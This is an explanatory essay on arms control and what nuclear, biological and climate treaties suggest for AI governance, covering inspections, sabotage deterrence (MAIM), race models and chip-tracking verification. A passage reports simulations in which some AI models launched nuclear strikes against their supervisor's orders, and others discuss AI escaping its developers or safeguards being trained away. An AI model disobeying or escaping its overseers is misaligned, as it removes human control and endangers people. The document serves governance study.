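Let *S* = 50, *G* = 200 and *k* = 5. If secret arming has a 10% chance of success, the rival needs to detect at least 22% of failed attempts, and if the chance is 20%, it needs to detect about 63%. Suppose the inspected country can safely allow inspections that catch at most half of all attempts. An agreement is then possible on the slower weapon (10%) but not on the faster one (20%). If inspections revealed only violations, some agreement would always be possible in this model, however tempting it was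 to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman tested their explanation on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, and spies and newspapers could follow its construction. The powers reached no agreement on aircraft or armies, because a factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and countries with conscription could quickly expand their forces. Inspection could have worked, since the Allies had used it in Germany after the First World War. But British officials worried that inspectors would discover how weak Britain's forces were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard", and that France would then stop trusting Britain's promise to protect it.

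American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a freeze on nuclear missiles in 1964, but concluded SALT I eight years later, after satellites had made it much easier to count missile silos. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were smaller and moved on trucks, so satellites were not enough to monitor them. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections, then decided that it could not accept them at its own sites. The treaty succeeded with narrower inspections. At one factory, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little military harm.

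**Iraq.** Saddam Hussein had suspended his chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, which American officials took as a sign of guilt. Coe and Vaynman think he was mainly afraid of being overthrown, because the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact coup plotters. The office that hid the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, and almost all the blocked visits were to his palaces or other sensitive sites. In recorded meetings, he and his officials discussed the danger inspections posed to the regime.

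Coe and Vaynman argue that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without this conflict between openness and safety. That claim seems too strong. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited palaces and reported finding no proof of active weapons programmes, but the United States invaded the following March.

### Other reasons rivals don't agree

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* puts more weight on whether both governments want an agreement in the first place. Even when both would gain from one, each may hold out for better terms. In 1946 Baruch's team preferred no deal to a compromise, so a safer form of inspection would not have been enough to produce an agreement.

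Governments may also want different things from arms control. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer 2018) identifies three aims: disarmament, stability and military advantage. Maurer thinks President Nixon's government pursued all three in the ABM Treaty. Coe and Vaynman reply that even a government seeking superiority should prefer to get it without paying for an arms race. But this holds only if both sides expect the race to end the same way. American officials in 1946, for example, expected a far longer nuclear lead than they got.

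Domestic politics can change what leaders are willing to accept. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. The INF talks fit both of her explanations, because Gorbachev came to power between the two rounds and the inspection plan also changed. It is hard to say which mattered more.

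Detection also deters cheating only if someone acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, complains that the United States usually avoids confronting violators because it wants to keep the arms control process alive. The United States did leave the INF Treaty over an alleged Russian violation, but only after years of complaints. Better inspections alone may not stop a country from cheating if it expects such a slow response.

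### What usually makes treaties work?

Evidence from a wider range of treaties also suggests that enforcement matters. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) searched 24,096 records for statistical evaluations of treaties among more than two countries. They found 224 and combined the 82 that had enough detail in one analysis. The analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier said in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

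*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what their drafters intended. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable benefit overall. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, and was associated with poorer human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

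Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. This is consistent with Coe and Vaynman, who expect inspection to work only if the rival punishes cheating.

Trade treaties worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because members can easily retaliate. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that countries exchange benefits through trade agreements. If one country raises an illegal tariff, another can withdraw a benefit. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange, and a government gains nothing by mistreating its own citizens in response to abuses elsewhere. The Montreal Protocol, an environmental treaty, gained some of the same leverage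 by limiting trade.

Treaties negotiated in smaller groups, which Poirier puts at fewer than about five countries, also seemed to do better. In Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, Hoffman adds that researchers found much smaller effects when they measured from ratification rather than signature, and none when they measured from a treaty's entry into force. He thinks negotiations work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal. Another possibility is that governments tend to sign when they are already changing course.

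The review offers little evidence on the main nuclear treaties, because SALT, INF and New START each began with two parties. A finding of no measurable effect can also reflect a lack of good evidence, and an average for environmental treaties can hide one that worked very well. But Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater are also pessimistic. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, they argued that many environmental treaties were designed for more manageable problems and now produce meetings and decisions with little practical effect, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

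### The cases side by side

The table compares eight efforts on five conditions that people often use to explain success. A substitute is an affordable way to get what a country would otherwise give up. For a country considering a nuclear weapon, an ally's protection could be a substitute.

| Effort | Visible harm | Few actors | Cheap substitutes | Checkable limits | Enforcement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
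| Atomic bomb, 1946 | Yes | Yes | No | Only with intrusive inspection | In the American plan | No agreement |
| Warships between the wars | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Threat of a new arms race | Restraint for over a decade |
| US–Soviet missile treaties | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Threat of a new arms race | Real limits, none now in force |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | Yes | No | For countries with strong allies | Mostly | Uneven | Nine nuclear powers |
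| Biological weapons | Partly | No | For nuclear powers | No | Very weak | Large-scale Soviet cheating |
| Smallpox | Yes | No | Not needed | Yes | Not needed | Eradication |
| Ozone layer | Yes | Yes | Soon after the treaty | Mostly | Trade limits | Near-total phase-out |
| Climate | Growing | No | Only recently | Mostly | No | Warming continues |

No single factor separates the successes from the failures. Everyone had seen what the atomic bomb could do by 1946, but governments still failed to control it. The smallpox campaign succeeded even though it needed dozens of countries and had no penalties. Most emissions from fossil fuels are fairly easy to estimate, yet countries have not cut them enough.

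Almost every condition favoured the ozone treaty, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. The treaty itself created some of these conditions by speeding up the search for substitutes.

The most consistent difference may be how much countries had to give up. Governments lost little by eradicating smallpox, and CFC producers could sell replacements. Sweden decided it was safer without nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, valued its germ weapons and kept them despite promising to give them up. Enforcement matters most when countries must give up a lot, but governments are also less willing to accept it then.

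### How much can so few cases show?

Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only eight rows, so many explanations will fit it. People who fill in such a table also know how each effort ended, which can influence whether they count the relevant actors as "few" or an inspection system as good enough.

The US Senate opposed Kyoto's terms but later approved the Kigali Amendment, which suggests that substitutes and industry support are important. But the two votes were 25 years apart and Kigali, unlike Kyoto, required developing countries to make cuts, so these differences may also explain the change.

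Another problem is that countries tend to sign treaties they already expect to keep, so members' compliance may be weak evidence of a treaty's effect. The political scientist Jana von Stein raised this objection to earlier research on whether members of the International Monetary Fund kept their commitments on currency restrictions. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) accepts that this selection effect is a real problem but argues that a treaty can both attract countries likely to comply and make them comply more than they otherwise would. Selection can also hide successes. If a government never seriously considers a weapon because a treaty makes the weapon unattractive, historians may find no abandoned programme to count.

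The record of survival may be misleading. Suppose people in 1945 had thought their safeguards were equally likely to be sound or to leave a 50% chance of human extinction by today. Having survived, they could raise their confidence that the safeguards were sound from one-half to two-thirds. But people can only look back at history if they survived it, however dangerous it was. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this "anthropic shadow" leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have left nobody to study them.

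Some philosophers think survival is still evidence. If fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss, he has good reason to suspect they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have noticed if they had killed him. The dispute matters less for nuclear war than for extinction, because even a very severe nuclear war would probably leave billions of people alive to record that deterrence had failed. The absence of such a war is therefore evidence about deterrence, though eight decades is a short time in which to observe a rare event.

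## Where do the comparisons with AI hold, and where do they fail?

The older threats hold lessons for AI only where AI shares the features that affected their outcomes. Most people who look for such lessons start with nuclear weapons. For her 2025 review, Hatz searched academic databases and the web and selected 43 English-language works that used nuclear history or strategy to make recommendations about AI.

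She sorted the works by the problem each tried to solve. Some look at how people in the 1930s and 1940s managed a powerful technology while it was still new and uncertain. Others take ideas about rivalry from the Cold War, or propose treaties and institutions, often modelled on the IAEA. A newer group covers domestic safety rules and borrows from the regulation of nuclear power stations. One proposal in that group would require AI developers to show in advance that certain risks stay below a fixed limit.

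Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not much alike. Words such as "deterrence" and "stability" help people say precisely how competition over AI differs from the Cold War. Failures such as the Baruch Plan are warnings, and because serious officials once considered giving up national control of atomic technology, people can propose something equally drastic for AI without sounding absurd.

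That is a low bar, because hardly any comparison could fail if finding a difference also counts as a lesson. Hatz's search also favoured writers who already thought we could learn from nuclear history. Her conclusion is reasonable for people who want ideas, but anyone who wants to copy an institution needs to know whether AI shares the features that made the institution work.

### Seven features compared

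| Feature | Frontier AI | Nuclear weapons | Dangerous pathogens | Greenhouse gases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces it | Mostly private companies | Governments | Laboratories, state programmes and nature | Almost everyone |
| Commercial value | Very high | None for the weapon, some for reactors | Little for the pathogen, high for related biology | Very high for the fuels |
| Scarce inputs | Advanced chips | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Few, apart from skill | None |
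| Ease of copying | Easy for anyone who has the model's files | Hard | Easy, since it grows | Not relevant |
| Visibility of harm | No catastrophe so far | Obvious since 1945 | Obvious in past pandemics | Gradual but measurable |
| Does harm rebound on the producer? | Yes, if it loses control | Yes, if it uses them and the enemy retaliates | Yes, if the disease spreads back | Partly; most falls on others |
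| Can it act against its owner? | Possibly | No | It can escape, but cannot plan | No |

Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. American and Soviet negotiators could promise to scrap missiles because their governments owned them, whereas a government that signs an AI treaty would also have to make its companies comply. This is possible with private companies, since governments banned CFCs, which chemical companies made. But a company such as OpenAI would have more of its business at stake than DuPont did, because frontier AI is its whole business and CFCs were only a small part of DuPont's.

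The spread of AI is harder to stop than the spread of nuclear weapons because AI models can be copied. Soviet scientists who had the design of the atomic bomb still needed years to build one, but someone who copies an AI model's files has the finished product. They still need chips to run it, and chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium.

The last two features affect what an agreement would have to prevent. A nuclear weapon in storage does its owner little harm, so deterrence can work by discouraging use. But if a developer might lose control of an AI system during testing, the danger starts before anyone decides to use the system against an enemy, and a promise never to attack with AI wouldn't remove that danger.

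Arms control has also never dealt with weapons that might resist their owners. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes simulations by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which some AI models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Behaviour in a simulation is weak evidence of what a system would do with real weapons, but it illustrates a risk that missiles do not pose, because a missile cannot disobey orders.

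The United States once told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, coded locks that stop unauthorised people from using a nuclear weapon. Jason Matheny, a former American security official whom Klyman and Piliero quote, wants an equivalent for AI, "a safety technology that you would want your competitors to use". The idea is appealing because each side is safer if the other's weapons are secure. But a lock on an advanced AI system might have to stop the system itself as well as unauthorised people. Sharing the technology would also be difficult. Ding (2024), one of the works in Hatz's review, found that rivals need a high degree of trust to share the more complex nuclear safety technologies, because sharing them risks exposing sensitive information.

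### How far does the nuclear comparison go?

Klyman and Piliero object to the nuclear comparison mainly because AI has no clear division between civilian and military use. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, which can run power stations on supplied fuel without making bomb material. By contrast, developers can train an AI model to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can cheaply remove those safeguards by training a copy a little further.

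*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, argues that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even an old, crude bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. The value of AI instead rises gradually with performance, so there may be no single step that a treaty could forbid. The essay accepts that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but calls the idea ambiguous and unproven.

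Historians of the nuclear age object that this makes the older technology sound too simple. Röhrlich, in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where peaceful use ended. India, for example, called its 1974 test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". France recovers plutonium from used reactor fuel to make more fuel, although the same process can supply plutonium for a bomb. Governments had to negotiate which activities to allow, and according to Röhrlich they adopted the rules they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

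Röhrlich's argument weakens the claim that physics made nuclear technology easy to regulate. But physics did help negotiators, who could argue about how far a country might enrich uranium because instruments can measure enrichment as a percentage. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutrons a warhead gives off, which experts on both sides can check. Researchers have no comparable way to examine an AI model and prove that it won't cause harm.

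The IAEA is a poor template for another reason. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) explains that the agency's inspections are aimed at countries without nuclear weapons. An exact copy for AI would concentrate on countries that are behind and leave alone the United States and China, where the leading developers are and where loss of control is most likely to begin.

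The AI Frontiers essay recommends existing bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel. Klyman and Piliero want governments to agree on rules of behaviour, such as limits on using AI in propaganda aimed at other countries. Both ideas suit ordinary uses of AI better than an IAEA-style agency would. They offer much less protection against a race to build a system that nobody can control, where building it is itself the danger.

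### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed an AI strategy based on nuclear deterrence. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower attacks because the other could destroy it in return.

Under MAIM, each government watches its rival's AI projects and disables any that seems close to giving the rival dominance. It might begin by secretly corrupting the training of a model, then move to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on other targets. If both governments expect this response, neither should try for dominance. Hendrycks said a government would respond this way if, for example, its rival had thousands of AI systems doing AI research with no human involvement.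 He expected this step to take months, long enough for the other government to notice and interfere.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is only loosely comparable to mutual assured destruction. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that under MAIM a government would have to act before its rival succeeded, so retaliation is not the main mechanism. Israel's bombing of reactors in Iraq and Syria and the American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 are closer precedents. However, Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond, while the United States and China both do.

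**Where is the red line?** Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a nuclear attack is an unmistakable trigger for retaliation. AI systems take over research gradually, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. It could also improve a model after training, when foreign spies might think the important work was over. One researcher interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) said that the more concrete a red line is, the more "decoupled" it becomes from the danger. For example, a limit on the number of chips is easy to state but doesn't measure how much research the AI is doing.

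Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that threats of sabotage will persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it, because developers can save copies of a model during training and restart from the last good one. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. The essay describes tabletop exercises in which players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly.

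Large data centres may also become less necessary. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, expect better algorithms and chips to let developers build systems more capable than today's best with less equipment, spread over more sites. Sabotage could then delay progress but not prevent it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that, for sabotage to work, security at an AI project would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists, yet weak enough for a rival government to observe the project and damage it. No government that feared sabotage would want to leave its projects that vulnerable.

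If companies and governments improved their defences, missiles might be the only threat left. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that considers bombing a building where it wrongly believes its rival is training a forbidden system. To avoid a war, the rival's leaders would have to understand why the missiles were coming and why they shouldn't retaliate. That could be difficult, since the crew of the submarine B-59 had trouble interpreting even practice depth charges.

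An uncontrolled race could also lead to nuclear war, since a government about to lose might attack to stop its rival from winning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether the race is more dangerous than the threats meant to stop it.

AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends MAIM against Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, who called its threats coercive. It replies that the country seeking total dominance is the aggressor, and that international norms will adapt as they did to mutual assured destruction. This might justify sabotage, but it doesn't make sabotage more likely to work or help a government decide when to attack. MIRI proposes an earlier red line, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of compute, which outsiders could monitor more easily. This would delay some of the benefits of AI.

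Other strategists would rather reduce the fear of losing the race. Cold War governments put missiles in hardened silos and submarines so that they could survive a surprise attack, which reduced the pressure to fire first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) draws on the same history and proposes greater resilience as a way to deter conflict over AI. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. These plans depend less on accurate spying than MAIM does, because a country can strengthen its own defences without knowing exactly what its rival has built. However, they would do little about an AI system that escaped from its developers.

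MAIM is more convincing as a description of what a frightened government might do than as an arrangement that two governments could rely on.

### What AI shares with pathogens

A leak can be permanent in both biology and AI. Once a virus has spread or thousands of people have downloaded a model, nobody can collect every copy. Doctors contained the 1978 smallpox outbreak in Birmingham because it was small and they had a vaccine, but AI developers have no equivalent protection against a stolen model.

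Theft of AI models is also a realistic prospect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale, where the top level means a developer can withstand the most determined attacks by well-equipped governments. In 2025 people generally put AI companies at level two or three. Sometimes a competitor doesn't need to steal a model, because it can train its own on the answers a better model gives to paying customers.

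Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing some precautions from biology. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model in a secure facility before releasing it, much as scientists must for experiments on deadly pathogens. Governments would sort AI laboratories by how dangerous their work is, and the agency that licenses a laboratory would be separate from the one that can close it. These ideas transfer fairly well because they depend on what could go wrong, regardless of what the staff intend. Like precautions against mirror bacteria, they matter most before release.

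A virus copies itself inside the people it infects, while a stolen AI model needs computers, electricity and usually someone to operate it. That leaves some chance of limiting the damage after a theft, unless the model can obtain computers for itself.

Biological threats are also a poor guide to whether governments will give up something they value. The United States saw little military use for the germ weapons it renounced, and mirror bacteria had no commercial value. AI is useful every day to businesses and armies, and its owners can direct it at particular tasks. A more relevant warning is the Soviet Union's secret germ weapons programme, which it ran despite having signed the treaty banning such weapons.

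### What AI shares with greenhouse gases

The climate comparison fits best where the harm from AI would be gradual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a future in which every system does what its users want, but competition pushes people to hand over more and more decisions until they no longer control their own institutions. Each company that automates a department gains from it and contributes only slightly to the overall loss, much as each driver contributes only slightly to global warming. Nobody intends the result in either case, so there is no attacker to deter.

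Both problems also involve powerful industries with a great deal to lose. CFC producers sold replacements, and an AI company could similarly sell narrower or slower systems. But its customers might switch to a competitor with a more capable system, which makes AI look more like fossil fuels than CFCs in this respect.

The number of producers is more encouraging, because only a few companies can afford to train the most advanced AI models. While that remains true, an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the development of these models. It would not cover the millions of people and businesses that use them, so it would do less about a gradual loss of control than about a race to build the most powerful system.

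Some of the works in Hatz's review suggest copying the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes the findings hard for them to disown later. But its major assessments come five to eight years apart, and an AI report on that schedule would be out of date long before the next one appeared. Climate scientists can express most of the problem in tonnes of gas and degrees of warming, but AI researchers have no equivalent unit of danger.

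A respected expert panel does not produce an agreement by itself. The climate panel issued its first assessment in 1990, and emissions kept rising. The ozone panels are a more promising model for AI, because their reviews fed directly into decisions about tightening a treaty that already had binding limits. An expert panel on AI would probably achieve more if governments had first agreed to reconsider specific rules each time it reported.

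### When holding back is in a government's own interest

When one country cuts its emissions, most of the benefit goes to others, but a leading AI developer might protect itself by holding back, because its own system could ruin it. A simple game-theory model shows that whether this makes restraint worthwhile depends on what the developer's government believes.

Suppose two governments can each race to build a dominant AI system or hold back. If both hold back, the outcome is worth 3 to each. If only one races and keeps control, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race and keep control, each has an even chance of getting 4 or 0, which averages 2. If either loses control, both get −6. The table gives one government's average payoff under three beliefs about the risk of losing control.

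| What the government believes | Both hold back | It races alone | Only its rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The winner will keep control | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| A race has a 20% chance of ending in loss of control | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | 0.4 |
| The chance is 20% if one races and 50% if both do | 3 | 2 | −1.2 | −2 |

A government that expects safe dominance does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing gets it 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. In this usual form of the collective action problem, both governments race and get 2, when both could have had 3 by holding back.

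With a 20% risk, racing alone is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2, less than the 3 the government gets if both hold back. It will now hold back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but will still race if it expects the rival to race. Any risk above 10% has this effect. In the last row, a second racer raises the risk so much that the government should hold back even if its rival races, because holding back is worth −1.2 and racing is worth −2. This requires a risk above 40% when both race, and few governments are likely to believe the risk is that high without very strong evidence.

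Both governments need to see the danger. If one expects to dominate safely, it will race whatever its rival does, and the rival will then race too, even if it believes in the 20% risk.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use similar tables to argue that racing is in nobody's interest. They start with the payoffs in the first row, then lower the value of a race between two countries from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because dominance may be out of reach. A small lead might not be enough, and rivals could steal or sabotage the leading model. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy (the better choice whatever the rival does).

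Those numbers don't quite give a government reason to hold back. It would do equally well by racing or holding back if its rival held back, and better by racing if its rival raced, so a government worried about its rival would still race. Holding back is the better response to a rival's restraint only if racing alone is worth less than a shared pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to think it is when they acknowledge that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, and that assumption supports their case better than the figures they chose.

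They also warn that a country can cause the race it fears by convincing its rival that there is no alternative. A RAND model gives less reason to hope that a race can be avoided. It compares the perceived benefit of being first with the perceived risks, and its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

### What happens when one side is ahead

A table of this kind treats the two countries as equals that choose once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) studies a race between a leader and a laggard, and asks when a government will deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard won't use the risky technology until it has caught up. If they are intensely hostile, it may use the technology sooner.

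Hatz also highlights the results that races between closely matched rivals are particularly dangerous and that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. For example, suppose a government will accept a 10% risk of disaster. Its system carries a 16% risk today, and another year of testing would reduce this to 4%, so it waits. Then a discovery cuts today's risk to 8%. The government deploys at once and takes twice the risk it would have taken after waiting. This depends on the government deploying as soon as the risk is tolerable, which fear of a rival encourages.

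*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses a model to show that races are usually more dangerous when a slight advantage in performance greatly increases the chance of victory. If AI Frontiers' essay is right that the strategic value of AI rises gradually, an AI race should be less dangerous than a race for a single decisive weapon. But leaders who believe the winner will take everything may cut corners on safety even if they are mistaken.

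*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a laboratory game in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. The players risked no real disaster, so the result is better evidence of how competition affects people's choices than of how a government would treat a danger to its own country.

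The leader in a race to develop a dangerous technology may be able to persuade a laggard to stay out by offering something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyses a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous line of technology and the leader shares other discoveries, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology to states that forgo nuclear weapons. Such a deal can sometimes hold without an outside enforcer. When the rewards for being first are high, though, it works only if the gap between the rivals is neither too wide nor too narrow. A laggard that has nearly caught up has little reason to give up its chance of winning, and a leader that is far ahead may see no need to offer a deal.

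## Could states check that others were keeping an AI agreement?

A government that gives up a dangerous line of AI research would want proof that its rivals had done the same. Nuclear negotiators have worked on this problem for more than half a century. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) reviewed their methods and asked which could work for AI.

### How nuclear inspectors do it

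The SALT I agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites to check compliance because Moscow feared that inspectors would spy. Later treaties made satellite monitoring easier, for example by forbidding both countries to hide mobile missiles under nets.

Satellite images can show how many silos a country has, but not how many warheads each missile carries. Under the INF Treaty, START I and New START, each government therefore gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations, and kept it up to date. Even a false list is useful, because a visit to a single base can show that the entry for that base is wrong, whereas disproving a false national total might take visits to most bases.

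Inspectors then checked the lists. New START allowed each side up to 18 visits a year. Staff at the base opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Glaser (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*, counts about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty.

IAEA safeguards work like a financial audit. The hardest step in building a bomb is getting the uranium or plutonium, so the agency keeps track of the material. Each government declares how much it has and where, and inspectors check these declarations against what they count, weigh and sample. They seal containers and install cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

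The agency bases its inspection targets on the "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of the isotope U-235. Inspectors return every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a government could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, they aim for at least a 90% chance of detecting a diversion.

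Random sampling makes inspections affordable. Suppose a large store contains thousands of cans and someone has removed material from one in ten. If inspectors measure 22 cans at random, they have about a 10% chance (0.9^22) of missing every altered can. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), which studies disarmament at Uppsala University, puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. The agency's verification budget in 2022 was about $150 million.

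### South Africa and Iraq

South Africa secretly dismantled its six bombs before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and disclosed them two years later. Inspectors compared the operating records of its enrichment plant with the uranium it had declared, and found no sign that any was missing. The accounting worked, but the inspectors had the help of a government that wanted to be believed.

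In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the declared sites that IAEA inspectors regularly visited. The inspectors' job was to account for declared material, and they had little power to look for anything else. They discovered how far the programme had gone only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

Governments responded with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. The IAEA still depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. Baker found no known major failure of this stronger system, but only one country, Iran, is known to have pursued a weapons programme while under it. The good record is therefore weak evidence of how the system would do against many determined cheats.

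### What could an AI agreement limit?

Governments could limit the size of training runs, the size of data centres, or what a finished model can do. A limit on abilities would address the danger most directly. For example, governments might agree to ban the release of any model that tests show helps people make biological weapons. But inspectors would need to know that the model they tested was the one the developer was using, and that the developer wasn't keeping a more capable one elsewhere.

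A training run is easier to define, since developers can count the operations it uses. But from outside the building, observers can see only a large site with many chips, heavy cooling and a big electricity supply. Power use alone doesn't show whether the chips are training an AI model or simulating the weather.

Most proposals therefore start by counting chips. AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, but people can send those over the internet. Advanced chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could register each new chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre, much as the IAEA follows uranium. MIRI's *Mechanisms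 to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because searching for secret data centres looks difficult.

Inspectors would have to know what chips were doing as well as where they were. Uranium can't become part of a bomb while it stays sealed, but a chip that never leaves its rack can run a chatbot one day and train a prohibited model the next. Baker suggests that chips keep a log that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

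Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators overcame. Developers would need affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and governments would need to start with a limited system that they could expand. As of 2023, nobody had built the inspection methods. Baker acknowledged that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and would probably accept less inconvenience for it.

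*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four questions. Did the developer produce its models as declared? Do those models pass the agreed tests? Is all the computing in known data centres accounted for? Are there any hidden data centres? The last two questions have equivalents in nuclear inspections, where Iraq accounted for the material at its known sites while hiding other sites.

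The fourth is also hard for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten report estimates by Epoch AI that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it had located data centres holding only 15% of the total. It was looking only for large sites with public records, so governments could find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten still think that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. The eight proposals they compared focused more on watching known sites than on finding hidden ones.

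### A limit that gets weaker every year

The amount of uranium needed for a bomb depends on physics. Critics say the IAEA's figure of 25 kg is too high, perhaps by a factor of two to eight, but the agency could fix that with a single correction, whereas the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms.

Suppose governments ban training runs above 10^26 FLOP because they fear what such a run could produce. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the same result will take

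10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

three years later. A developer could then build the model that the ban was meant to prevent with a run 27 times smaller than the limit, and break no rule. If bombs improved in the same way, 25 kg of uranium would fall to less than 1 kg in three years.

Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would have to find ever smaller sites. Satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a site that size would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. Three years later, about 370 chips could produce the same result in the same time, using less than half a megawatt. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as limits fall. Tracking new chips from the factory would remain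 feasible for longer.

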